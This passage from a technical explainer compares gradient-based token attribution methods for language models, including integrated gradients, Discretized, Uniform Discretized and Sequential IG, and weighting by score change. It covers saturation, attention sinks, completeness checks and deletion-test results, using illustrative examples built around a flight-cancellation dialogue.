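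A cosine similarity of 1 means that two sets of attributions are proportional, and 0 means they are unrelated. By this measure, full IG resembles the flat part more than the steep part, and the two parts don't resemble each other much. Even with the split at 99% of the change, the flat part's attributions were 1.6 times as large as the steep part's in Inception-v3.

A flat score doesn't require small gradients. Write $c_i(\alpha)$ for the contribution of token $i$ at position $\alpha$ on the path, which is its gradient there multiplied by the difference between input and baseline and summed over the coordinates. The slope of the target score $g(\alpha)$ is the sum of these contributions:

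$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_{i} c_i(\alpha)$$

The slope is zero whenever the features' contributions cancel, however large they are. The function used earlier to illustrate saturation has only one feature, so its gradient must be zero where the function is flat, but a real network has thousands of features whose contributions can cancel. The flat part of the path is also usually longer than the steep part, so moderate gradients there add up over a greater distance.

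Here is how this could affect the running example, with new invented figures for "Sorry":

| | Steep part | Flat part | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| flight | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| was | 0.1 | −2.4 | −2.3 |
| cancelled | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

"My" now ranks above "cancelled", although it gets nearly all its credit where the score rises by only 0.4.

The flat part's attributions correctly record how the score responds at those points, so the case for ignoring them is empirical. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels starting with the highest-ranked, then in a separate run starting with the lowest-ranked, and measured the area between the two score curves. A larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3 the area was 0.28 with the steep part alone, 0.25 with full IG and 0.16 with the flat part alone, and the order was the same for the other two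 networks. Adding a little noise to the image also changed the steep part's attributions less. However, the pixel-removal test replaces pixels with the baseline value, so it may favour gradients collected near the baseline.

The choice of target score also affects the gradients in the flat part. If the target is a probability $p$, the softmax factor $p(1-p)$ suppresses them when $p$ is close to 1. This may be why the 2016 study, which used probabilities, found gradients of nearly zero at full brightness, while the 2020 study, which used logits, found large ones. With log-probabilities, the factor is $1-p$, which would also suppress the gradients for a near-certain reply token. For "Sorry", with a probability of 0.37, the factor is 0.63, so most of the flat part's gradient would remain.

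### Weighting gradients by the change in score

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, proposed weighting each point on the path by how fast the score changes there. In the notation above, the attribution of feature $i$ becomes

$$A^{\mathrm{IDG}}_i=\int_0^1 c_i(\alpha)\,g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

A point where the score is exactly flat then contributes nothing. They also run a first pass with evenly spaced points to find where the score changes quickly, and then place more of the path points there. In one example, 31 of 50 points went to the first fifth of the path.

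In tests on 5,000 photographs and three image classifiers, the method beat IG and three other variants in all 12 comparisons. On one classifier, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.167 for IG with evenly spaced points. Moving the points lowered it to 0.146, weighting the gradients to 0.135, and doing both to 0.110.

Walker and colleagues claim that the method keeps completeness as long as the score never falls along the path, but this is wrong. The attributions add up to

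$$\sum_i A^{\mathrm{IDG}}_i=\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$$

For the one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the path and then stays flat, the slope is 2 on the first half, so the attribution is $2^2\times 0.5=2$, although the score rises by only 1. Rescaling the attributions could correct the total, but falling scores are a more serious problem. If a word lowers the score, its contribution and the slope are both negative, so their product is positive, as if the word had raised the score. This could easily happen with text, since the probabilities in the 2016 language model fluctuated before they settled.

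The idea also may not transfer from photographs to text. A photograph at 2% brightness is still a photograph, and Sundararajan and colleagues presume that the training images included some dim ones, but an embedding at 2% of its length corresponds to no word. If a language model's score changes fastest near a zero baseline, weighting by the change gives the most influence to the least natural inputs on the path.

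### The attention sink

*Jacobian Scopes* blames this end of the path, and in particular the attention sink, for IG's poor results on language models. Attention weights over the current and earlier positions come from a softmax, so they must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful. Trained models tend to put the surplus weight on the first token, whatever it is. The information taken from that token is typically small in magnitude, so the large weight has little effect.

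Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common this is. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights, and they counted the heads in which the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average. In texts of 64 tokens, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B did this, and the figure for the chat version was almost the same. With random tokens instead of natural text, it was still 91%, so the sink has little to do with meaning. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with attention weights that didn't have to add up to 1, no sink appeared.

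The sink can extend beyond the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that keeping the first four tokens was enough to restore a model's performance, while keeping only one or two was not.

### Large gradients near a zero baseline

The appendix of *Jacobian Scopes* analyzes one text for which LLaMA-3.2 predicts whether a person is "liberal" or "conservative". The norm of the plain gradient attributed "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia". A version of IG with a zero baseline and 20 path points instead gave far more weight to the first few tokens.

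To find out why, the paper plots the norm of each token's gradient at several points on the path. The pattern close to the real input matches that of the plain gradient. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often have the largest gradients. About 1% of the way from the baseline to the input, the gradients are large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, and shrink roughly exponentially with position. The paper concludes that unnatural inputs near the baseline trigger the attention sink and their large gradients then dominate the integral.

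Something may well go wrong near the baseline, but the attention sink is a doubtful explanation. At the zero baseline, every token has the same embedding. Gu and colleagues tested texts with the same property, made of one token repeated, and the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 99% to 0% in LLaMA3-8B. They prove that this happens because the LLaMA models encode position only inside the attention calculation. If all the input vectors are identical, any weighted average of them is that same vector, so the vectors at every position remain identical in each layer and nothing distinguishes the first token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly finds that repeated tokens attract about as much attention as the first token normally does.

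At 1% of the path, the embeddings differ slightly, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. But the appendix plots gradients and omits the attention weights, which would be the direct evidence for a sink. The explanation would be more convincing for GPT-2, whose position vectors distinguish even identical tokens. In its largest version, 62% of the heads kept their sink on repeated tokens, and swapping the first position vector with the fifth mostly moved the sink to the fifth token.

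Early tokens can also dominate without any sink. If attention near the baseline is spread evenly, each position averages over itself and all earlier ones. With the rest of the network left out, two such layers make the last position of "My flight was cancelled" depend 52% on "My", 27% on "flight", 15% on "was" and 6% on "cancelled". The shares roughly halve from one word to the next because early words reach the end by more routes. A third layer raises the share of "My" to 72%. This simplified calculation produces the pattern in the appendix from causal attention alone.

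The large gradients have a possible explanation of their own. As noted for zero baselines, many models divide each vector by its overall size before processing it. Take a token with two coordinates, 3 and 4, and a score equal to the first coordinate divided by the vector's length:

$$F(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}}$$

Shrinking the vector to 1% of its length leaves the score at 0.6 but makes the gradient a hundred times larger:

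| Position on the path | Contribution of coordinate 1 | Contribution of coordinate 2 | Sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 38.4 | −38.4 | 0 | 54 |

The signed sum is zero at both points because changing the vector's length doesn't change the score, but the norm still grows as the vector shrinks. In real models the signed sum would not be exactly zero, because they add a small constant to the divisor and also pass the undivided vector on to later layers. The constant also limits the norm's growth when the vector is very close to zero.

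*Jacobian Scopes* takes the norm of each token's IG scores instead of their sum, so positive and negative scores no longer cancel. The plots have a similar limitation because they show the norm of the gradient, which includes directions in which the path never moves. Neither result shows how much credit the early tokens would get from IG as originally defined.

The diagnosis also rests on a single text. The paper suggests that the same distortions probably weaken IG in its deletion tests, which cover six models. But the path points in those tests start at 5%, so the scores don't include the gradients at 1%. A proper test of the explanation would plot each token's signed contribution $c_i(\alpha)$ along the path for many texts, together with the attention weights, and repeat this with a baseline other than zero.

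The evidence so far suggests that gradients can be misleading near either end of the path, for different reasons. Near the real input, the text is almost natural, but the score can be flat, and large contributions that cancel can distort the ranking. Near the baseline, the score may change a great deal, but the inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Fixing one problem can worsen the other. Keeping only the steep part of the path removes the flat region, but with text it may keep mostly unnatural inputs. Skipping the start of the path, near the baseline, removes those inputs but may also discard most of the change in score that IG is supposed to explain.

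For dialogue, a baseline that keeps the template fixed may help with the second problem. The first token of the dialogue history would then keep its real embedding at every point on the path, so the usual attention sink would probably stay in place. The embeddings of the user's words would still pass through unnatural values.

### What the completeness check can detect

In the example "the shareholders claimed more", the IG scores of the four words add up to 0.5322, and Sundararajan and colleagues give the probability of "than" as 0.5307. If the baseline probability is close to zero, the sum exceeds the difference in score by about 0.3%.

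A large gap usually means too few path points. Suppose the log-probability of "Sorry" rises by 4.0 in total, with 3.0 of that in the first 2% of the path and the other 1.0 spread evenly over the rest. With 20 evenly spaced points, the first lies at 5%, past the steep rise, and the attributions add up to only about 1.0. With 200 points, four fall within the steep rise and the sum is about 4.0. An analyst who wants to examine a steep rise close to the baseline therefore needs a fine grid, because a coarse one can miss it.

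GradientSHAP handles such a jump badly. With this one baseline and five random draws, there is a 90% chance that no draw lands in the first 2% of the path, and the attributions then add up to about 1.0. If one draw lands there, they add up to about 31. The average over many runs is still 4.0, but no run with five draws comes close to it.

For a reply, checking each column of the attribution table is better than checking the total, because an excess of 0.5 for "Sorry" would cancel a shortfall of 0.5 for "about". Percentages can also mislead when the target score hardly changes. In the earlier table, the message raised the log-probability of "that" by only 0.4, so an error of 0.1 is 25%, while the same error for "Sorry" is 2.5%. Reporting the absolute gap avoids this.

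One can also apply the check to any stretch of the path. Between positions $a$ and $b$,

$$\sum_i\int_a^b c_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha=g(b)-g(a)$$

This shows where the error arises, so the analyst can add points there instead of everywhere. Getting the scores at the dividing points takes only a few extra runs of the model.

Attributions can have the correct total and still rank the words very differently. The table in which "My" outranks "cancelled" adds up to exactly 4.0. Different paths can also rank the words differently, although all of them satisfy completeness exactly. Suppose the score is the product $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ stands for "flight" and $x_2$ for "cancelled", and both go from 0 to 1. If the path raises one value to 1 before the other, the score stays at 0 until the second value starts to rise, so the second word gets all the credit. The straight path raises both values together and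 gives each word half.

The completeness check also can't detect unnatural inputs, because completeness holds whether or not the points on the path resemble text. Norms don't satisfy completeness, so an analyst who wants to display them should first run the check on the signed scores.

Comparing the rankings from, say, 100 and 1,000 points is also useful. If two words change places, the numerical error is still too large to rank them, even if both totals are correct. If the ranking is stable, more points won't fix any remaining problem, which lies in the baseline, the path or the model.

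## Paths made for text

A straight path from the embedding of a blank token to the embedding of "cancelled" consists almost entirely of vectors that the model never received in training, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens occupies only 100,000 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Three methods try to fix this by changing the path. Discretized IG and Uniform Discretized IG bend it towards the embeddings of real words, while Sequential IG moves one word's embedding at a time and leaves the rest of the text as it is. Their evidence comes from classifiers and a model that picks out answers in a passage, and much of the reported improvement may be due to the baseline rather than the path.

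### Discretized IG

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured how far a path is from real words. They took the distance from each point on a word's path to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary, then averaged over points and words. For a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the average was 0.344 on the straight path and about 0.23 on the path they propose, which is closer to real words but still some distance from them.

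They build it separately for each word, starting at the word's embedding $w$ and working towards the baseline $w'$, which is the padding embedding. To get a path of $m$ points:

1. Look up the nearest neighbours of $w$ in the vocabulary, for example the nearest 500. These are the candidates.
2. Check every coordinate of each candidate. If it lies between the values of $w$ and $w'$, keep it. Otherwise, replace it with a value that is $1/m$ of the way from $w$ to $w'$.
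3. Choose one candidate as the anchor. The Greedy rule picks the one that step 2 moves the least. The MaxCount rule picks the one with the most coordinates already in range.
4. Add the adjusted anchor to the path. Repeat the search among the anchor's neighbours, with the adjusted anchor in place of $w$ in the range check, and end at the baseline.

Suppose "cancelled" had the embedding (1, 1, 1), the baseline were (0, 0, 0) and $m$ were 10. The candidate "grounded", at (0.5, 0.5, 2.0), has one coordinate out of range, and step 2 moves it 1.1, to (0.5, 0.5, 0.9). The candidate "delayed", at (0.6, 1.05, 1.05), has two coordinates out of range, but step 2 moves it only 0.21, to (0.6, 0.9, 0.9). MaxCount picks "grounded" and Greedy picks "delayed".

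All words move along their paths together. If $x^{(k)}$ is the whole text at step $k$, counted from the baseline, the attribution of token $i$ is

$$A^{\mathrm{DIG}}_i(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{k}\frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial x_{ij}}\big(x^{(k+1)}_{ij}-x^{(k)}_{ij}\big)$$

Sanyal and Ren require every coordinate to move in only one direction because they believe this sum approximates the integral only on such paths. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* points out that this isn't necessary. If a coordinate overshoots and comes back, the return steps have the opposite sign, so the sum still approximates the integral. The adjustment in step 2, which moves anchors away from real words, is therefore mathematically unnecessary.

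Like all path methods, Discretized IG satisfies completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom. Implementation invariance holds only between models with the same embedding table, since the search uses that table. Discretized IG does not satisfy symmetry in general, because two interchangeable coordinates can move at different rates along a bent path.

Completeness is also harder to achieve in practice. Sanyal and Ren found that IG's completeness gap fell from 8.1% with 10 points to 0.7% with 300, while Discretized IG's rose from 2.3% to 11.0%, because more points produce a different path instead of a finer version of the same one. The steps can also be very uneven. With 30 points, a coordinate that has to be adjusted at every step moves a thirtieth of its remaining distance each time, so after 28 steps it still has 39% of the original distance left, which it covers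 in one jump. Inserting midpoints between neighbouring points three times reduced the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%. But midpoints bring back straight lines between words, and the results on the log-odds test described below became slightly worse.

### What the word-like path improved

Sanyal and Ren tested nine classifiers: BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each trained on three collections of film reviews (SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes). They used three metrics, all based on the 20% of words with the highest attributions:

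- Log-odds replaces these words with padding and measures the change in the log-probability of the predicted class. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes them and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency keeps only these words and measures how far the probability falls. Lower is better.

On SST2 with DistilBERT, log-odds improved from −0.950 for IG to −1.222 for Discretized IG with the Greedy rule and −1.259 with MaxCount. On all three BERT classifiers, however, gradient × input had better sufficiency than either version of Discretized IG. Sanyal and Ren's tables therefore don't fully support their conclusion that Discretized IG beat IG, GradientSHAP, gradient × input and DeepLIFT on every metric for eight of the nine classifiers.

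Two results also cast doubt on whether closeness to real words caused the improvement. MaxCount gave points closer to real words than Greedy did on all nine classifiers, yet Greedy had better comprehensiveness on eight of them. In another experiment, Sanyal and Ren chose each anchor at random from the vocabulary. On IMDB with DistilBERT, log-odds was −0.446 for IG, −0.834 with random anchors and −0.878 with the best search rule. Random anchors thus achieved about 90% of the best rule's improvement over IG, and about 65% on Rotten Tomatoes. Sanyal and Ren take this as evidence that being close to any word helps. But step 2 also adjusts the random anchors, so these points may not be close to any word, and almost any departure from a straight line to padding might have helped.

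People also ranked explanations of 50 sentences from each of two datasets by how well the explanations justified the prediction. On average they preferred Discretized IG to IG, which is evidence only that its explanations are more plausible.

### Sequential IG

Sequential IG gives each word its own baseline, which is the real text with only that word replaced by the mask token. Call this text $x^{(i)}$ for word $i$, and let $x'_{ij}$ be the coordinates of the mask embedding. The score of each coordinate is

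$$A^{\mathrm{SIG}}_{ij}(x)=(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x^{(i)}+\alpha(x-x^{(i)})\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

The method adds up the scores of each word's embedding coordinates and then divides all the word scores by their norm. The path is still straight, but the model always receives the real embeddings of every word except one.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* shows that completeness holds for each word separately. Before the division by the norm,

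$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}A^{\mathrm{SIG}}_{ij}(x)=F(x)-F(x^{(i)})$$

The right-hand side is the change in score when the mask token replaces word $i$, which two runs of the model give exactly. Every path from the mask token to the word gives the same total. The path affects only how that total is divided among the coordinates of the embedding, which a heat map doesn't show. Sequential IG is therefore a slow way to compute occlusion, which means replacing one word at a time and recording the effect.

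The word scores no longer add up to the difference between the text and a fully masked one. Suppose the log-probability of "Sorry" is −1.0 with the whole message and −5.0 with all four words masked, and that masking one word at a time gives:

| Masked word | Log-probability of "Sorry" | Score of the word |
|---|---|---|
| My | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| flight | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| was | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| cancelled | −4.6 | 3.6 |

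The scores add up to 5.2 instead of 4.0. Masking either "flight" or "cancelled" removes their joint effect, so that effect is counted in both scores. Repetition causes the opposite error. If the user writes "My flight was cancelled. They cancelled it!", masking either "cancelled" leaves the other in place, and both could score close to zero. Dialogue histories often repeat information, so this is a serious weakness for explaining replies. IG changes both copies together and can divide the effect between them.

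*Sequential Integrated Gradients* also says that symmetry fails in general, and gives as a counterexample a model that treats its two words interchangeably. The counterexample doesn't work, because if the two words are the same, masking either one has the same effect, so their scores are equal. Symmetry can fail for single coordinates of different words. For example, let the model's output be $x_{11}x_{12}x_{21}$, a product of two coordinates of word 1 and one of word 2, with all of them 1 in the input and 0 in the mask embedding. Swapping $x_{11}$ and $x_{21}$ never changes the output, but $x_{11}$ gets a score of 0.5 and $x_{21}$ gets 1. The two words still get equal scores of 1 each.

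### Results with GradientSHAP and gradient × input

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* repeated the 2021 experiments on the same kinds of classifier, once with the mask token as baseline and once with padding. Discretized IG used the Greedy rule with 30 points and the other methods used 50. These are the comprehensiveness scores, with the mask result before the slash and the padding result after it:

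| Classifier | Gradient × input | GradientSHAP | IG | Discretized IG | Sequential IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.112 / 0.112 | 0.303 / 0.191 | 0.445 / 0.251 | 0.384 / 0.310 | 0.473 / 0.466 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | 0.076 / 0.085 | 0.261 / 0.146 | 0.405 / 0.227 | 0.263 / 0.249 | 0.440 / 0.398 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.092 / 0.092 | 0.219 / 0.146 | 0.345 / 0.235 | 0.287 / 0.292 | 0.392 / 0.393 |
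| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.077 / 0.082 | 0.289 / 0.117 | 0.534 / 0.186 | 0.304 / 0.297 | 0.564 / 0.585 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.043 / 0.047 | 0.204 / 0.110 | 0.441 / 0.169 | 0.186 / 0.187 | 0.404 / 0.291 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.089 / 0.087 | 0.172 / 0.088 | 0.302 / 0.117 | 0.207 / 0.192 | 0.364 / 0.352 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.068 / 0.068 | 0.237 / 0.147 | 0.341 / 0.208 | 0.273 / 0.257 | 0.331 / 0.378 |
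| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.062 / 0.062 | 0.194 / 0.103 | 0.354 / 0.151 | 0.223 / 0.153 | 0.361 / 0.318 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.143 / 0.143 | 0.204 / 0.161 | 0.307 / 0.201 | 0.293 / 0.267 | 0.390 / 0.360 |

Discretized IG beats IG on all nine classifiers when the baseline is padding, but loses to it on all nine when the baseline is the mask token. This reverses the main result of the 2021 paper, and *Sequential Integrated Gradients* reasonably concludes that it weakens the case for paths through real words. IG's average comprehensiveness over the nine classifiers rises from 0.19 with padding to 0.39 with the mask token.

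Sequential IG performs about the same with either token, averaging 0.39 with padding and 0.41 with the mask token. With the mask token, it beats IG on seven of the nine classifiers, usually by a small margin. Part of this advantage comes from the test itself, because Sequential IG ranks words by the effect of replacing each one, and comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing the highest-ranked words.

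In every row, GradientSHAP ranks below IG with either token, and gradient × input ranks last. The other two metrics, log-odds and sufficiency, mostly give a similar order. On SST2 with DistilBERT and the mask token, they are −0.412 and 0.375 for gradient × input, −1.32 and 0.258 for GradientSHAP, −1.96 and 0.151 for IG, and −2.02 and 0.099 for Sequential IG. Log-odds is less suitable for comparing the two baselines. Gradient × input uses no baseline, but its log-odds on SST2 with BERT changed from −0.454 to −0.263, probably because the test also switched from padding to the mask token.

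Sequential IG takes far more computation than IG because it needs a separate path for every word. Explaining BERT's output on 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days on one graphics card, or 3.6 minutes per review. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* suggests using fewer points. SST2 sentences average about 25 words, so Sequential IG with 10 points per word takes about as much computation as IG with 250 points. With these settings on BERT, Sequential IG had a comprehensiveness of 0.373, against 0.352 for IG. But the fairer comparison is with plain occlusion, which gives the exact word scores for a 25-word sentence in 26 runs of the model.

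An independent test by Aghababaei and colleagues found less benefit from Sequential IG. They compared it with IG on their RoBERTa model for agency, using a zero baseline for both. Sequential IG improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about 10 tokens. It took 4.66 seconds per short text, ten times as long as IG. They used 300 points for both methods on the very short texts, but only 50 for Sequential IG on the longer ones to limit computation, so numerical error may have affected the results for longer texts. They left out Discretized IG, partly because the 2021 results showed no consistent improvement on RoBERTa.

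### Uniform Discretized IG

Sinha Roy and Kundu object that Discretized IG doesn't control where its path goes. Each anchor depends on the previous one, so the points may bunch together or wander far from both the word and the baseline. They combine the two approaches:

1. Place evenly spaced points on the straight line between the baseline, which is the mask token, and the word.
2. Find the nearest words in the vocabulary to each of these points.
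3. Choose an anchor for each point with the Greedy or MaxCount rule.
4. Adjust the anchors so that every coordinate moves in one direction only, as in Discretized IG.

The points in step 1 are evenly spaced, but the anchors can be unevenly spaced, although each is chosen from words near its own point on the line. The method satisfies the same axioms as Discretized IG, including completeness in theory. In practice, the median completeness gap on six sentiment classifiers was between 15% and 31%, compared with 30% to 110% for Discretized IG. On SST2 with DistilBERT, Sinha Roy and Kundu report a gap of 33% for Discretized IG, while Sanyal and Ren had reported 3.7%, although both papers give the same log-odds, −1.229. Neither paper gives a formula for the percentage, so they may have calculated it differently.

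Sinha Roy and Kundu tested BERT and DistilBERT on the same three collections of film reviews. Their method improved comprehensiveness on five of the six classifiers and tied on the sixth, but these experiments changed the baseline along with the path. Their IG scores for SST2 match the 2021 scores with a padding baseline to three decimals. The last column below adds the scores for IG with a mask baseline from *Sequential Integrated Gradients*:

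| Classifier | IG | Discretized IG | Uniform Discretized IG | IG with mask baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.389 | 0.445 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.345 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.365 | 0.534 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.302 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.245 | 0.273 | 0.341 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.250 | 0.233 | 0.280 | 0.307 |

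Ordinary IG with the mask token has the highest comprehensiveness in every row, which suggests that the new baseline explains most or all of the improvement. However, the scores come from different papers and the IMDB samples weren't the same, so comparing them is risky.

Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested their method on a BERT model that answers questions by marking where the answer starts and ends in a given passage. They used 950 questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, and removed the top half of the tokens. For the start position, their method had a comprehensiveness of 0.742, against 0.732 for IG and 0.724 for Discretized IG. For the end position, the scores were 0.751, 0.738 and 0.735. These differences are small, and the model selects its answer from the passage instead of writing it.

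With 30 points, Uniform Discretized IG took six times as long as IG, and Discretized IG took twice as long. Using more points didn't help much. On Rotten Tomatoes with BERT, Uniform Discretized IG had a comprehensiveness of 0.285 with 10 points and 0.280 with 30.

### Real words and natural sentences

Discretized IG and its uniform version search for each word's path independently, so at some step "My flight was cancelled" might become something close to "Your plane were confirmed". Each token is real, but the sentence is ungrammatical and its meaning has changed. Opposites often occur in similar contexts, so "confirmed" is a likely neighbour of "cancelled". A gradient computed at that step describes how the model responds to good news about a flight, for which an apology would be a strange reply.

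Sanyal and Ren acknowledge the problem, saying that the choice of points should take the meaning of the whole sentence into account and that their search rules don't strongly enforce this. Their distance measure can't detect the problem either, because a random string of vocabulary words would get a perfect score of zero. The probability that a language model assigns to the string of anchors at each step could serve as a better measure, but none of the three papers reports it.

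Sequential IG keeps the sentence largely intact, though the changing word still passes through vectors that belong to no token. These vectors don't affect the word's exact score, which depends only on the two ends of the path, but the text with one masked word must be a reasonable input. Madsen and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of faithfulness, under which an attribution must predict the effects of changing the input and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way. Masking a single word comes close to meeting this condition for BERT, although later training as a sentiment classifier normally uses unmasked text.

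### Use on dialogue models

Most dialogue models have no trained mask token. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* recommends padding for GPT-2, and Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend padding or the zero vector for GPT models, but neither paper tests its recommendation. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* also suggests adapting the method to models that write text by keeping earlier tokens fixed and masking later ones. Masking later reply tokens would make no difference, because causal attention already prevents them from affecting the prediction. If the later part of the dialogue history were masked instead, the model would no longer be responding to the user's full message, which would change the question being studied.

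Recent experiments on models that generate text have not filled the gap:

- Sarti and colleagues include Discretized IG in Inseq, but their translation study used plain gradients, gradient × input and IG.
- Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, used Inseq to compare eight methods on translation models, including IG, GradientSHAP and gradient × input, but none of the three text paths.
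- Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, tested IG and nine other methods on four decoder-only models, again without the text paths. They describe Discretized IG as a measure of local sensitivity, although it collects gradients along a whole path.
- Nguyen used IG with a straight path from a zero baseline to explain generated answers of up to 16 tokens.

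The cost of a full attribution table also differs greatly between the methods. With 200 tokens of dialogue history, 30 reply tokens and 20 points on each path:

| Method | Full table | Summed reply score only |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 20 × 30 = 600 gradient computations | 20 |
| Discretized IG or Uniform Discretized IG | 600 gradient computations and a word search | 20 and a word search |
| Sequential IG | 200 × 20 × 30 = 120,000 gradient computations | 4,000 |
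| Replacing one token at a time | 201 runs without gradients | 201 runs without gradients |

At 20 gradient computations per second, IG would take 30 seconds and Sequential IG 100 minutes. Twenty points may also be too few, since Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 on their translation model. With 100 points, IG would need 3,000 gradient computations and Sequential IG 600,000.

The other two methods need to search for words only once per history, because a word's path doesn't depend on which reply token one is explaining. The extra time should therefore matter less for a 30-token reply than it did for a classifier with one output. Discretized IG can also look up neighbours in a list prepared in advance. Uniform Discretized IG can't do this as easily because its search starts from points between words, so this history requires up to 4,000 separate vocabulary searches.

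The method in the last row of the table gives the same word scores as Sequential IG does before dividing by the norm. It takes one run with the real history and 200 more, each with one history token replaced.

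## Deletion tests on models that generate text

Replacing tokens and running the model again is also the most common way to check an attribution. A deletion test replaces the tokens that a method ranks highest and measures how far the target score falls. The score should fall a lot if the model relied on those tokens. IG beat GradientSHAP and gradient × input in every such comparison on the classifiers in the last section. The methods rank differently on models that generate text, and their ranking changes with the model and with what replaces the deleted tokens.

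### A small example

Suppose the log-probability of "Sorry" is −1.0 after "My flight was cancelled". Method A ranks the words "cancelled", "flight", "My", "was", and method B ranks them "My", "cancelled", "flight", "was". Blanking the top one, two and three words might give these log-probabilities:

| Words blanked | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.6 | −1.1 |
| 2 | −4.8 | −4.7 |
| 3 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
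| Average change from −1.0 | −3.8 | −2.6 |

Method A scores better because of the first deletion. After three deletions, both methods have blanked the same words and must score the same, so a test that started with three words deleted would show no difference between them.

The test uses only the ranking of the words by attribution. A method whose attributions were all ten times too large would get the same result, so a good score is no evidence that the sizes of the attributions are right. The test also needs a random ranking for comparison, because blanking almost any word does some damage.

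### IG and gradient × input on six models

The appendix of *Jacobian Scopes* attributes IG's weakness on language models to unnatural inputs near the zero baseline. The main evidence for that weakness is a deletion test on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. The first, LAMBADA, contains story passages whose last word a reader can guess only from the whole passage. The second contains German sentences from TED talks followed by English translations, and the model predicts the last English word.

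For each passage, the test replaces the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and records the change in the log-probability of the correct word. It then combines the three changes with the trapezoidal rule, which gives the 10% result half of the total weight. The paper calls the result an average, but its formula doesn't divide by the width of the range, 0.15. A score of −1.12 could therefore mean an average fall of 1.12 or of about 7.5. This makes no difference when comparing methods. More negative is better, and the standard errors are 0.01 or 0.02. Each cell gives the score for LAMBADA and then for translation:

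| Model | Random | IG | Gradient × input | Fisher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.26 / −0.30 | −1.19 / −1.04 | −1.28 / −1.04 | −1.32 / −1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.23 / −0.19 | −0.69 / −0.61 | −1.12 / −0.77 | −1.17 / −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 / −0.25 | −1.71 / −1.36 | −1.72 / −1.35 | −1.77 / −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 / −0.20 | −1.39 / −1.12 | −1.39 / −1.11 | −1.41 / −1.15 |
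| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 / −0.41 | −0.69 / −0.87 | −1.56 / −1.36 | −1.67 / −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 / −0.18 | −1.50 / −1.34 | −1.70 / −1.17 | −1.81 / −1.20 |

Gradient × input clearly beats IG in six of the twelve comparisons, and in five the two are within 0.01 of each other. IG clearly beats gradient × input only on Gemma-3 4B with translation. Averaging the gradient over 20 points on the path, as IG does, made almost no difference on the Qwen models, and on Gemma-3 1B it removed most of gradient × input's advantage over a random ranking.

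In these tests, both methods rank tokens by a norm, which ignores the sign, so the results don't quite apply to the usual versions. A word that strongly lowers the correct word's score therefore ranks high, and blanking it raises the log-probability, which makes the method look worse. The attributions also explain the correct word's logit, while the test measures its log-probability. The correct word isn't always the one the model would have produced, so a comparable test on a dialogue model would use attributions for a human reference reply rather than the model's own.

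### A score for the whole predicted distribution

The last column of the table is for the Fisher score, which *Jacobian Scopes* introduces. The score measures how strongly each input token affects the whole predicted distribution, and it doesn't use the correct word.

Write $h$ for the model's final vector at the position where it predicts the next token, and $W$ for the matrix that turns it into logits, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. If $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, the Fisher information matrix is

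$$F=W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)W$$

This is the covariance matrix of the rows of $W$, with each row weighted by the probability of its token. After a small change $\delta$ to $h$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$. The leading eigenvector $u_1$ of $F$ is therefore the direction in which a small change to $h$ alters the predictions most. The score of input token $i$ is the norm of a gradient, computed with $u_1$ held fixed:

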